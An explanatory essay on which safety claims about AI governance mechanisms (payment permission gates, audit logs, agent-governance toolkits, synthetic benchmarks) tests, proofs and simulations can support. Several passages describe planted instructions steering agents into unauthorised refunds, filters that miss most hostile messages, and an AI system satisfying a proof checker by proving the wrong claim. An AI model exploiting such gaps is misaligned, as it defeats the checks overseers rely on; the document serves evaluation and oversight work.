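# Which Safety Claims Simulation on Synthetic Data Can Support

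## What a safety claim says, and what it means to specify, simulate or test it

A safety claim is a statement that a named version of a system has a named property, under stated conditions, at a stated rate or without exception. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long gathered such claims into safety cases, documents that argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted this practice for AI models and for governance mechanisms, which are technical or organisational devices that monitor, verify or limit what an AI system or its developer does. Examples include permission systems for AI agents, audit logs and methods for checking how a developer uses its computing power.

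Much of the evidence about governance mechanisms comes from synthetic data, which is generated by rules, a simulator or a generative model rather than recorded from the situation it represents. Some mechanisms have no evidence beyond a written design. Papers may still describe these mechanisms as safe, validated or ready, so a reader who wants to know what has been checked has to start with the claim.

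### Version, property, conditions, rate, confidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true or false statement about a property of a particular object. The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), is also based on claims supported by argument and evidence, and its basic concepts include property, conditions, and uncertainty and confidence. A sentence has to be fairly specific to count as a claim under this definition.

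Suppose a company gives an AI agent a budget and lets it buy supplies online. To stop unauthorised payments, the company puts a permission gate between the agent and its bank account. The gate is software that receives each payment request and releases the money, refuses, or asks a person. The claim "the payment gate is safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that version 2.3 of the gate, with a fixed list of suppliers and a limit of $500 per purchase, releases fewer than one unauthorised payment in 10,000 requests from an agent that reads ordinary supplier websites. The claim also needs a level of confidence, such as 95 per cent.

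*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, treats the version under test as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and operating context. Each piece of evidence must include the configuration that produced it. If the company changes the model its purchasing agent uses, old results may no longer apply. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on models that an outside firm updates without notice, so the company may not know that the model has changed.

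A rate needs a unit, such as prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. For four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts had produced such a response. Readers therefore can't work out from the card what share of responses were bad, which is the rate a user would encounter. The payment gate has the same problem, because one failure per 10,000 requests and one per 10,000 completed purchases are different claims.

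Confidence describes the evidence, not the system. Kaur calculates that even if none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the system's harm rate could still be as high as 0.57 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Authors often leave out parts of a safety claim. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of AI safety cases and found that claims of the form "no worse than the baseline" frequently came without a numerical threshold or without saying how safe the baseline was. One of their example claims describes a system as "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This states a property and conditions but no rate or confidence level, and they treat it as a placeholder for more specific, lower-level claims.

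### Existence, comparison, rate and absence

Claims also differ in the evidence they need. An existence claim, which states that a failure can happen, needs only one reproduced case, and that case can come from invented data. If a made-up supplier page twice gets an unauthorised payment through the gate, the gate can fail in that way. Kaur observes that a reproduced failure shows something about what a system is capable of that no number of clean runs can show. It does not show how often the situation arises outside the test. The scoring must also be right, since a faulty test can report a failure that never happened.

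A comparison claim is a claim that A fails less often than B. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment authorisation, supports the claim that AI models make forbidden transfers less often with an external authorisation layer than without one. The models requested payments under policies that determined which payments were allowed. Without the layer, 140 of 76,842 evaluations (about one in 550) contained a transfer that the policy did not permit. With the layer, 0 of 69,297 did. Of the evaluations with the layer, 25,370 contained a successful payment, so the layer did not reach zero by refusing every request.

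Simulation suits comparisons fairly well, because a test environment can get the absolute numbers wrong and still rank two designs correctly, provided its faults affect both alike. But comparisons need more data. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of one per cent has less than a five per cent chance of getting through 299 prompts without causing harm, but that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate requires about 3,679 prompts per model.

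A rate claim, such as fewer than one unauthorised payment in 10,000 requests, also requires test cases that resemble the requests the gate will receive. Kaur shows that without an assumption connecting the two, a clean result on test inputs sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. The zero result in *APort Vault* is strong evidence about the benchmark's own tasks, but a company whose suppliers and attackers behave differently would need a reason to think the result applies to its own requests.

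An absence claim states that something never happens. Tests can refute such a claim, but no number of tests can prove it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply this to AI models in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that a model has a capability, but not as evidence that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. Their argument is weaker for a simple mechanism such as the payment gate's spending rule. The rule is a few lines of logic, and a mathematician can reason about every case, so an absence claim about the rule could be proved even though one about the agent that sends the requests could not.

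### Five statuses of one payment gate

A property of a mechanism can have one of five statuses. It is specified if the designers wrote it down and nobody ran anything to check it. It is proved if it follows mathematically from a model of the system and a list of assumptions. It is self-tested if the software passed tests that its own developers wrote. It is simulated if somebody observed it while the system ran on invented inputs or in a modelled environment. It is field-tested if somebody observed it with the inputs, users and conditions of the intended use. A plausible version of the payment gate has properties with each of these statuses.

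| Property of the gate | What somebody has done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no way to pay except through the gate | The designers wrote it into the design document; nobody has looked for another route | Specified |
| The approval rule never accepts a sum above the limit it receives | A mathematician derived it from a model of the rule | Proved |
| The gate refuses an approval that has expired | The developers wrote tests for it, and the software passes them | Self-tested |
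| Hostile text on a supplier's page does not lead to an unauthorised payment | The developers ran the agent 2,000 times in an invented marketplace and saw none | Simulated |
| Every payment that leaves the account appears in the gate's log | An accountant compared the log with three months of one firm's bank statements | Field-tested |

The overall claim, that the gate stops unauthorised payments, is less well supported than most of the rows, because it also requires that the agent has no way to pay except through the gate, and nobody has checked that. If the agent can reach a card number saved in a web browser, it can pay without approval even though the proof about the approval rule is still correct.

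The statuses cannot be ranked by strength either. The proof covers every possible sum but applies only to a model of the rule, while the accountant's comparison uses real payments from one firm over three months. The comparison also lends some support to the unchecked property in the first row, because a payment that bypassed the gate would appear on the bank statement but not in the log. This support is weak if nobody attacked the firm during those months.

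The evidence for real products is just as mixed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records what an AI agent did and seals the record against later alteration. Tamper detection is self-tested, since the verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering that the author tried, but it would not catch someone who holds the signing key and signs a false record. Replaying a recorded run without calling a live model worked as intended in all ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. The design lets an outside auditor check a record with standard tools, but none has yet done so, so that property is specified. A further layer that maps records onto named regulations exists in code, but the paper does not evaluate it. A technology readiness level, which is a single rating of maturity from 1 to 9, would hide these differences.

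### Checking against the specification and against the world

Verification checks that a system or model matches its specification, and validation checks that it matches the world well enough for its purpose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with each other across company boundaries, contains an invented case in which a system could pass verification but fail validation. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which lasts for days, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the corrected limit.

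If the specification required one check before negotiations began, the software met it and would pass every verification test. But the specification was wrong about how companies behave, because people change limits. The limit was also a mistake at first, and a gate can't detect that by comparing prices with the limit.

The same difficulty affects the oracle, meaning the rule, person, model or measurement that decides the correct answer to a test case. One line of arithmetic can check whether the gate respects a $500 limit, but somebody has to ask the company whether it would have wanted the purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, separates an agent's technical authority to pay from the user's permission for a particular purchase. It treats the line between them as something to learn for each person, with three possible answers instead of a fixed allow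 or deny. In *APort Vault*, the benchmark's policies are the oracle, so the count of unpermitted transfers is unambiguous but leaves out every transfer that a policy permitted and a real owner would have regretted.

How good the synthetic data and the oracle have to be depends on the context of use, which is the exact question the simulation is meant to answer and the part its answer plays in a decision. An engineer who wants to know whether version 2.4 has broken something that worked in version 2.3 can rely on the 2,000 clean runs in the invented marketplace, since other checks will follow. If a finance director used the same runs to justify dropping human approval for purchases under $500, the runs would replace a person's review, so the invented suppliers, including the dishonest ones, would have to resemble the real ones closely.

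### How three recent papers label their own evidence

Some authors have begun to mark their own results in this way. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, merge 154 obligations from the European Union's AI Act, the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, into 12 controls for AI in road transport. They supply software that computes how far a given deployment covers the obligations, and they sort their evidence into three levels:

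- Internal verification asks whether the catalogue of obligations, controls and documents is consistent with itself. The software followed every link and found none broken.
- Scenario demonstration asks whether the framework's properties hold when the architecture changes. The software ran on four deployments, from a city junction with 12 AI components to a rural one with two.
- External validation would take independent experts, practising auditors or a live transport programme. The authors state that they have not performed it.

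Butt and colleagues report a traceability score of 100 per cent, which shows that the catalogue has no broken links but not whether an expert would have drawn the same links. Their average coverage of 91.7 per cent, in the deployments with vehicle, roadside and cloud components, is a share of the obligations they extracted themselves, and they warn against reading it as compliance. They also wrote all four deployments, and no transport operator supplied data or reviewed them. The structural measures discriminate poorly between groupings, since none gave a reason to prefer twelve controls when the obligations were regrouped into eight. In one place they loosely call the two completed levels together "structural validation", but both levels compare the catalogue with itself or with material the authors invented, which is closer to verification.

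Srivastava distinguishes methodological implementation of R-BED, which shows that software follows a specification, from prospective validation, an independent study of whether the method improves outcomes. No such study exists. "Software tests show that code follows text, not that the method works," he writes. R-BED classifies each claim about a system as supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A separate scale records how independent the tester was, from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial stake.

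His worked example resembles the payment gate: a customer-service agent can issue refunds, and a server-side check limits the amount. Every count in it is invented, so it is more synthetic than *APort Vault*, where models actually ran. Planted instructions lead the agent to request an excessive refund in 3 of 20 scenarios, which refutes the claim that such instructions cannot override policy. None of 25 forced attempts at an excessive refund succeeds, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.7 per cent. The testers had set a ceiling of 10 per cent beforehand, so the claim that the rate is below it stays unresolved. After the team adds an independent control, a separate reviewer sees no success in 60 attempts, which lowers the upper bound to 6 per cent and supports the claim. The 10 per cent ceiling is for a restricted pilot with human approval; a general release would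 need a far lower one. The requirement that no unauthorised refund ever be issued remains unresolved because there is no evidence from conditions close to real operation. This blocks full deployment, and the agent is approved only for a pilot on 5 per cent of tickets for 30 days.

In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) re-examine the existing evidence for Praxa, an AI agent product. Creadore writes from a Praxa address, so this is also a self-examination. Their claims ledger uses six labels: verified, supported, preliminary, hypothesis, not established and rejected. One report on 139 test cases recorded no failures of the release check, although 27 cases had failed, because the developers had exempted known gaps from the check. In another document, a 94 per cent saving in the text sent to a model falls to 47 per cent when the preceding call is included.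 The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a calculation can be labelled verified while the broader statement a reader would take from it is labelled not established.

All three papers distinguish software that meets its specification from a system that works in use, and they report little or nothing about use. External validation is still to be done, there is no prospective validation, and all 264 follow-up scenarios that accompany the Praxa audit are marked "not run".

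The labels are not interchangeable. Butt and colleagues would count the payment gate's 2,000 clean runs as scenario demonstration. Under Srivastava's rules, a claim of one failure in 10,000 would remain unresolved, because 2,000 runs are too few. Creadore and Woakz could label the count verified and the claim about real purchases not established. Butt and colleagues' levels do not include a rate or a confidence, and they put an expert's opinion and a live deployment on the same level. Srivastava records version, bounds and independence, but the word "supported" alone does not show whether the test ran in a sandbox or on real transactions. The Praxa labels give neither the test environment nor the tester's independence. No scheme has a separate label for mathematical proof, so the payment gate's approval rule, its best-established property, would share a label with results of a quite different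 kind.

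## Specifications, proofs and developers' own test suites

Developers can specify a governance mechanism's properties, prove them, or check them with their own tests before running the mechanism on any outside data. Announcements often present this work as evidence that the mechanism makes AI agents safer, but that claim is about agents, attackers and users the developers have not yet observed.

### A design whose metrics have no values yet

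*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a layer of software between an AI agent and the services it uses. It resembles the payment gate, but it checks each action against three authorities. Delegated authorisation covers what the agent may access and spend. A "behavioural constitution" contains the owner's signed rules, such as when to ask a person first. A site action contract describes what the action does at the receiving end, including whether anyone can reverse it. The system's verdict (permit, review or deny) is the most restrictive of the three judgements. The system then issues a signed receipt with the action, the versions of the rules, the separate judgements and the outcome, so that an auditor can rerun the decision.

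The paper also specifies a benchmark in which every scenario has a correct verdict fixed in advance. Two of its metrics are:

- Accuracy = correct decisions ÷ total decisions
- Escape rate = violations executed ÷ total violations

Neither accuracy nor escape rate is enough alone. If 20 of 1,000 test actions were violations, a gate that permitted everything would be 98 per cent accurate but let through every violation, an escape rate of 100 per cent. A gate that refused everything would have an escape rate of zero but be only 2 per cent accurate. Kaul and colleagues also plan to compare the full system with versions that lack one or two of the authorities, which would show what each contributes. They have defined these metrics but leave all results to a future release.

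A reader can still check a specification for internal consistency, and this one has a gap. The threat model defines a successful attack as an authorised action that the owner did not intend, but the escape rate counts only actions that violate policy. If the owner forgot to write a rule, the escape rate leaves out unintended actions that the rule would have prohibited. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is only as good as the constitutions and contracts behind it. They also exclude prompt injection, which is text planted to redirect a model, although their adversary can influence what the agent reads. These two positions are compatible if AgentBound judges only the resulting action, but a company buying protection against manipulated agents would want to know that.

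The abstract presents AgentBound as replacing governance that people must trust with governance they can independently verify. At this stage, independent verification is itself a property in the specification. The design also requires users to trust the enforcement engine, the signing keys and the rule stores.

### What a theorem takes for granted

One property of AgentBound follows directly from its definitions. Rank the verdicts so that permit < review < deny, and let the combined verdict be the highest of the three:

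v = max(v₁, v₂, v₃)

If any authority denies the action, the maximum is "deny", so no authority can override another's refusal. This holds for every possible action.

As with the payment gate's approval rule, the proof does not cover payments that take another route. The guarantee also requires that the engine's code computes this maximum, that the verdict arrives before the money moves, and that nobody has stolen the keys. Kaul and colleagues list most of these conditions as assumptions.

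*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results that AI systems produce, breaks this kind of reasoning into a claim that an author states in words, an artefact that a machine checks (such as a formal theorem) and the verdict that the machine reports (such as "proof accepted"). A proof checker is reliable on the step from artefact to verdict, but no tool checks whether the artefact matches the claim. The mismatch can grow when an AI system writes the artefact and is judged only by whether the checker accepts it, because the system can then succeed by proving something other than the claim.

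Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied how often such assumptions fail in practice. A distributed system keeps copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers found 16 bugs across three systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) by reading the code and simulating faults in the network and file system.

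| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions the tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a client program repeated a condition that already held, so it could never fail |
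| The distributed protocols themselves | 0 | More than eight months of searching produced none |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. One crash occurred in code generated from the verified part, where a function ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use.

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that stops the system from executing the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification omitted this property and that it was not part of their definition of correctness. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug because applications generally rely on the property. The proof could not settle the disagreement, which was about what users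 expect.

The absence of protocol bugs is a considerable success for proof. Distributed protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the researchers found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs either. However, the sample is three research prototypes, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. Antithesis, which sells software testing, similarly concludes in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that a formal specification for Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, is a great starting point, but warns that specifications are rarely complete and that real code depends on its programmers' assumptions.

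This suggests that the payment gate's developers should examine its connection to the bank most closely after proving the approval rule. A duplicate confirmation or an incomplete message there could do more damage than an arithmetic mistake.

### A signed record can be authentic and wrong

Cryptography can prove that a record has not been altered, but as with NovaFabric's sealed records, a valid signature does not show that the contents are true. *Position* (2026), which argues for shared technical protocols in AI governance, makes the same distinction between integrity and truthfulness. It proposes that developers publish risk manifests, which are standardised documents about their AI systems. Cryptographic attestations can guarantee a manifest's integrity, but only outside validation can establish that its contents are true. It warns that without verification, manifests could turn into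 "compliance theater".

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, raise a more basic objection to cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders check a developer's claim without full access to the system. To build such a method, researchers have to turn a governance problem into a computation, and Paris and colleagues argue that the assumptions researchers make in doing so contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and people then trust the process more than they should.

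Suppose a developer proves, without revealing its model, that the model answered 98 per cent of a particular set of questions correctly. Even if the proof is flawless, a regulator would still need to know who chose the questions, whether customers use the same model, and who is responsible if the score has nothing to do with the harm that occurs. AgentBound's receipts have a similar limit. An auditor can rerun a decision to confirm that the recorded rules lead to the recorded verdict, but if the record misdescribes the action, the rerun will produce the same verdict because it relies on the same record.

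Signed records are still useful. *Position* points out that when a developer signs a false statement, others can prove it false, where before they could only dispute it. This makes lying riskier, but someone other than the developer still has to find out what is true.

### Mapping a risk, testing a feature, reducing a risk

Most governance software has not been proved correct, and its developers rely on tests instead. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft open-sourced in 2026, is a good example because its documentation is unusually full. The toolkit intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against the operator's rules. It also includes agent identities, audit logs and a kill switch. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes it as the first toolkit to address all ten risks on a list for AI agents that OWASP, a software security organisation, published in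 December 2025. The post pairs each risk with a feature and reports more than 9,500 tests. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an unofficial guide, reports more than 13,000.

These facts could support three claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What Microsoft offers |
|---|---|---|
| The toolkit has a feature mapped to the risk | A list that pairs risks with features | Lists for OWASP's agent risks |
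| The feature passes its tests | Test cases with expected results | More than 9,500 tests across the whole toolkit |
| The feature reduces the risk | A comparison of outcomes with and without it, under stated conditions | An internal trial with 60 test prompts |

Even the first claim requires some care, because the launch post uses the word "address" for features of very different strength. Microsoft's more detailed mapping, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, rates the toolkit's coverage as full for eight risks and partial for three. It describes itself as an internal self-assessment, not an audit. For the risk that people trust an agent too much, the launch post lists approval workflows, but the mapping says the toolkit has none built in. For poisoned memory, the post names a system in which several models vote, while the mapping names a tamper-evident log. The mapping rates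 coverage of both risks as partial.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a page that the project maintains alongside its code, is more candid than the announcement. Three of the limits it describes affect almost any claim about the toolkit:

- It governs what an agent does and not how the agent reasons. It does not detect planted instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning, or a harmful sequence of actions that the rules allow one by one.
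- Its audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it. It does not check what then happened in the outside world.
- It depends on correct configuration. If an operator installs the toolkit but loads no rules, it allows every action, and a dashboard may still show the agent as "governed".

The first limit is hard to reconcile with the detailed mapping, which lists goal hijacking as fully covered. The mapping defines this risk as hostile input that overrides an agent's intended goal, and the feature it lists checks incoming messages against a set of forbidden patterns. A test can show that the software blocks a message containing one of those patterns, but not how many hostile messages contain one. A feature can therefore be mapped to a risk and pass every test while most of the risk remains.

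The second limit conflicts with another Microsoft document, *Securing MCP*, a post about the protocol many agents use to find and call tools. The post says that the logs record every attempt, decision and "execution outcome". If the company with the payment gate relied on that sentence, it might treat a log entry as proof that a supplier had been paid. According to the limitations page, the entry would only show that the gate let the request through.

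The same page also qualifies Microsoft's advertised delay of less than 0.1 milliseconds, describing it as accurate for evaluating the rules alone. When agents on different machines exchange messages, checking identities and crossing the network raise the delay to between 5 and 50 milliseconds. A buyer could easily have mistaken the advertised figure for the delay of the whole system.

The *Securing MCP* post comes closest to evidence that the toolkit reduces a risk. Microsoft tried 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts on agents whose only protection was written safety instructions. The post reports a violation rate of 26.67 per cent, or "more than one in four adversarial scenarios". That matches 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts, but also 16 of all 60 prompts. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* says that the rate fell to zero on the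 same scenarios with the toolkit in place, and that this should end the argument about whether firm rules are worthwhile.

The result supports the claim that enforced rules worked better than instructions alone on these prompts. It is much weaker evidence about the rate of violations in use. Microsoft chose the 45 adversarial prompts for an internal test of its own product, so they were not a random sample of real attacks. Even if they had been, zero violations would be compatible with a rate of up to 6.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. None of the four Microsoft documents reports how often harmful actions occurred in real deployments with and without the toolkit.

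### Mistakes that code and tests share

A developer who misunderstands a requirement can build the same mistake into both the software and the test's expected result, so the test will pass. For example, the payment gate's developers might assume that a $500 limit excludes sales tax, write the code that way, and write a test that expects the gate to approve a purchase of $490 plus $40 tax. If the finance director meant the limit to include tax, the test will pass even though she would have refused the payment.

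A test can also be too weak to detect missing code. Microsoft's detailed mapping reports two incidents that the project traced to placeholder functions in its trust checks, which returned "true" for any input. A test that supplies only valid credentials will pass with such a placeholder, just as the faulty check in Chapar passed whatever the program did. Microsoft does not say which tests existed at the time. It has since added a tool that flags such placeholders as critical.

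One remedy is to compare several implementations of the same policy. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) does this for agent governance. An operator may enforce a policy in the agent's own code, in a gateway in front of its tools, in a web proxy, and in a hook that runs before a coding agent's actions. The operator relies on all four to make the same decision about the same action. Differential testing checks whether they do, and a disagreement reveals an error even if nobody has written down the correct answer. All four could still agree and be wrong in the same way.

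John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied that possibility in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a vote among the outputs. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. They accepted each version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

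Six versions never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer in more than 99 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than independent errors would have produced, because different people had found the same parts of the problem difficult. In two of those cases, eight versions failed at once.

Knight and Leveson studied programs written separately by different programmers, not test suites, so applying their result to developers' own tests is an extrapolation. But the developer of a governance tool often writes both the code and the tests from one reading of the requirements, so errors in the two probably coincide at least as often. AI coding tools may add to the problem when one model writes both the program and its tests.

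### How well test results predicted maintainers' decisions

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice measured how closely automated tests agree with human reviewers. Both studies concern ordinary software written by AI agents, not governance tools, but they bear on whether code that passes its tests would also satisfy a reviewer with broader standards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had already completed the tasks and written tests for them, which the agent did not see. Its code passed all the tests for a task 38 per cent of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own,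 three had poor documentation, and one got the main functionality wrong. The reviewers estimated that submissions that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average.

METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used better judges. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software problems with automated tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI system had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistency among reviewers.

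After that adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than by the automated tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Many of the rejections concerned style and project standards, which matter to a maintainer but may not affect whether a payment gate works, so these figures do not mean that half of tested code is unsafe. Other rejections were for code that failed to solve the problem or broke something else, and those failures do bear on a safety claim. The agents also had only one attempt each and could not respond to a reviewer. METR does not claim that they were incapable of acceptable work, and the newest model it tested dated from 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended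 a different benchmark because of growing contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions get into models' training data.

Tests can also reject acceptable solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to a code change may be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem. A failed test was therefore much more informative than a passed one.

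### What developers' tests are good for

That asymmetry is the main argument for large test suites. Developers run them after every change, and a failure shows a regression, meaning that something that used to work no longer does. If version 2.4 of the payment gate starts to accept expired approvals, the developers' own test will catch it within minutes, long before an outside evaluator could. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the developers wrote the test, as long as the expected result is right.

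Anyone can also rerun an open test suite. The Agent Governance Toolkit's code is public, so a sceptical customer can download it, repeat the tests and add new ones. Few statements about AI systems are so easy to check. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, audited 61 claims that 12 developers of AI models had made in public documents and found that an outsider could directly verify only 21 per cent of them from the information released. The consultancy Rubinlake, in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, similarly counts published mappings as an advantage because they make arguments about compliance auditable. Readers can see the inconsistencies between Microsoft's documents only because Microsoft published them.

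Writing a test forces developers to make a claim precise. To test "The gate respects spending limits", they have to decide the expected result for cases such as a purchase of exactly $500, a purchase in euros, and two purchases of $300 that arrive in the same second. The finance director can then read the list and object to any of those decisions.

Tests also work well alongside proofs. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for the parts the proofs had left out, and these tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool disables pieces of a program to check whether verification then fails, which could reveal a gap like the one in IronFleet's specification.

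The payment gate's developers could use the same method on their own test suite. If they switch off the check for expired approvals and every test still passes, none of the tests depends on that check. They could also run a set of attack scenarios with and without a feature that they have mapped to a risk. If as many attacks succeed with the feature as without it, they have no evidence that it reduces the risk, however many unit tests it passes.

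## Benchmarks built from synthetic cases

A program can generate 60,000 test cases in minutes, while a team writing them by hand might produce several thousand over the life of a project. The generated cases follow rules that somebody wrote, often the same person who wrote the mechanism under test. Reporting the results as an error rate makes them look more like a measurement of the world than a list of passed tests would.

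### Generator, oracle and score

A synthetic benchmark needs a generator, an oracle and a scoring rule. For the payment gate, the generator might build each payment request from a randomly chosen supplier, sum and approval age. The oracle gives each request a correct verdict (release, refuse or ask a person), usually by applying a written policy. The gate processes the requests without seeing those verdicts, and a scoring program records how often the gate's verdicts match the oracle's and which kinds of error the gate makes.

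Suppose the developers believe that an approval lasts 30 days. They build the gate to refuse older approvals, set the generator to produce approvals between one and 60 days old, and have the oracle mark everything over 30 days as a refusal. The gate will score 100 per cent, even on a million requests. If the company's real rule is that an approval also lapses when the manager who gave it leaves, the benchmark can't reveal the mistake. No generated request records whether the manager still works there, and the oracle would give the wrong verdict if one did. The benchmark is circular because the system, the cases and the oracle are all built on the same assumption, so their agreement is not evidence that it is true.

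A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the oracle. Let s be the share of cases in which the system agrees with the oracle, and r the share in which the oracle is right. The system can differ from the oracle in only 1 − s of the cases, so its true accuracy a on the same cases must satisfy

r − (1 − s) ≤ a ≤ r + (1 − s)

If the system scores 99 per cent, its true accuracy is within one percentage point of the oracle's. If the oracle is right 80 per cent of the time, the system is right between 79 and 81 per cent of the time. The authors therefore need separate evidence of how accurate the oracle is.

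### One ontology in three roles

Some designs use the same material to inform an agent and to test it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes testing company agents with an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, regulations and limits. The ontology gives the agent background knowledge. A program also generates at least two tests from each regulation in the ontology, including one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. A language model grades the answers against criteria from the same ontology, and an agent that passes at least 95 per cent of the tests receives a signed "Trust Certificate".

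Tuan and Sanyal count the triple use as an advantage, because a better ontology improves both the agent and its tests. But if the ontology omits a regulation, the agent lacks the rule, no test covers it and the grader doesn't check for it. They acknowledge this problem, but their formal measure of coverage doesn't account for missing regulations either, because it divides the number of regulations tested by the number in the ontology. An ontology with ten of a hundred relevant rules could reach 100 per cent coverage.

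Their pilot study measured coverage against a better denominator, a checklist of 125 requirements taken directly from statutes and official guidance. The checklist had 25 requirements for each of five combinations of industry and country, such as American healthcare and Vietnamese banking. Tests generated from the ontology covered 48.3 per cent of the list, about half of the 95 per cent that a certificate would require. To control for circularity, they withheld 30 per cent of the ontology's regulatory constraints from the generator, so tests generated from the full ontology might have covered somewhat more.

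The ontology did beat a common alternative, in which a model invents customer personas and combines them with types of scenario. That method covered 33.1 per cent, and the ontology kept its lead over it when two other language models generated the tests. A plain prompt that gave only the agent's role and industry covered 41 per cent, and the ontology's lead over it was not statistically significant. Higher coverage also did not mean finding more faults. The researchers planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests, those based on the ontology caught 40 per cent of the faults, the lowest figure of the four methods, although the study found no significant difference between them.

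Even the checklist was not fully independent, because the same author designed both it and the ontology. The paper calls the resulting safeguard a "pseudo-control". Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the tests, including its own. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

Circularity mainly undermines conclusions drawn from passed tests, so such tests can still find real defects. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that ran a screening agent in shadow mode, alongside its normal work. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, and the simulation then revealed the cause, a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

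### VeriWeave Govern on two sets of cases

In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested a mechanism first against their own oracle and then against other people's judgement. The mechanism, VeriWeave, stands between an AI agent and the company systems it tries to use. It denies a proposed action if any rule prohibits it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a rule calls for review, if required evidence (such as an approved change ticket) is missing, or if no rule applies. It allows all other actions.

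The first test, GovernBench, consists of 60,000 generated cases from five fields, including healthcare and financial services. Some contain attacks, such as forged signatures, outdated documents or many pieces of weak evidence in place of the one required document. The researchers compared VeriWeave with a role-based system, which bases decisions on the requester's role, and an attribute-based system, which also uses properties such as the sensitivity of the data.

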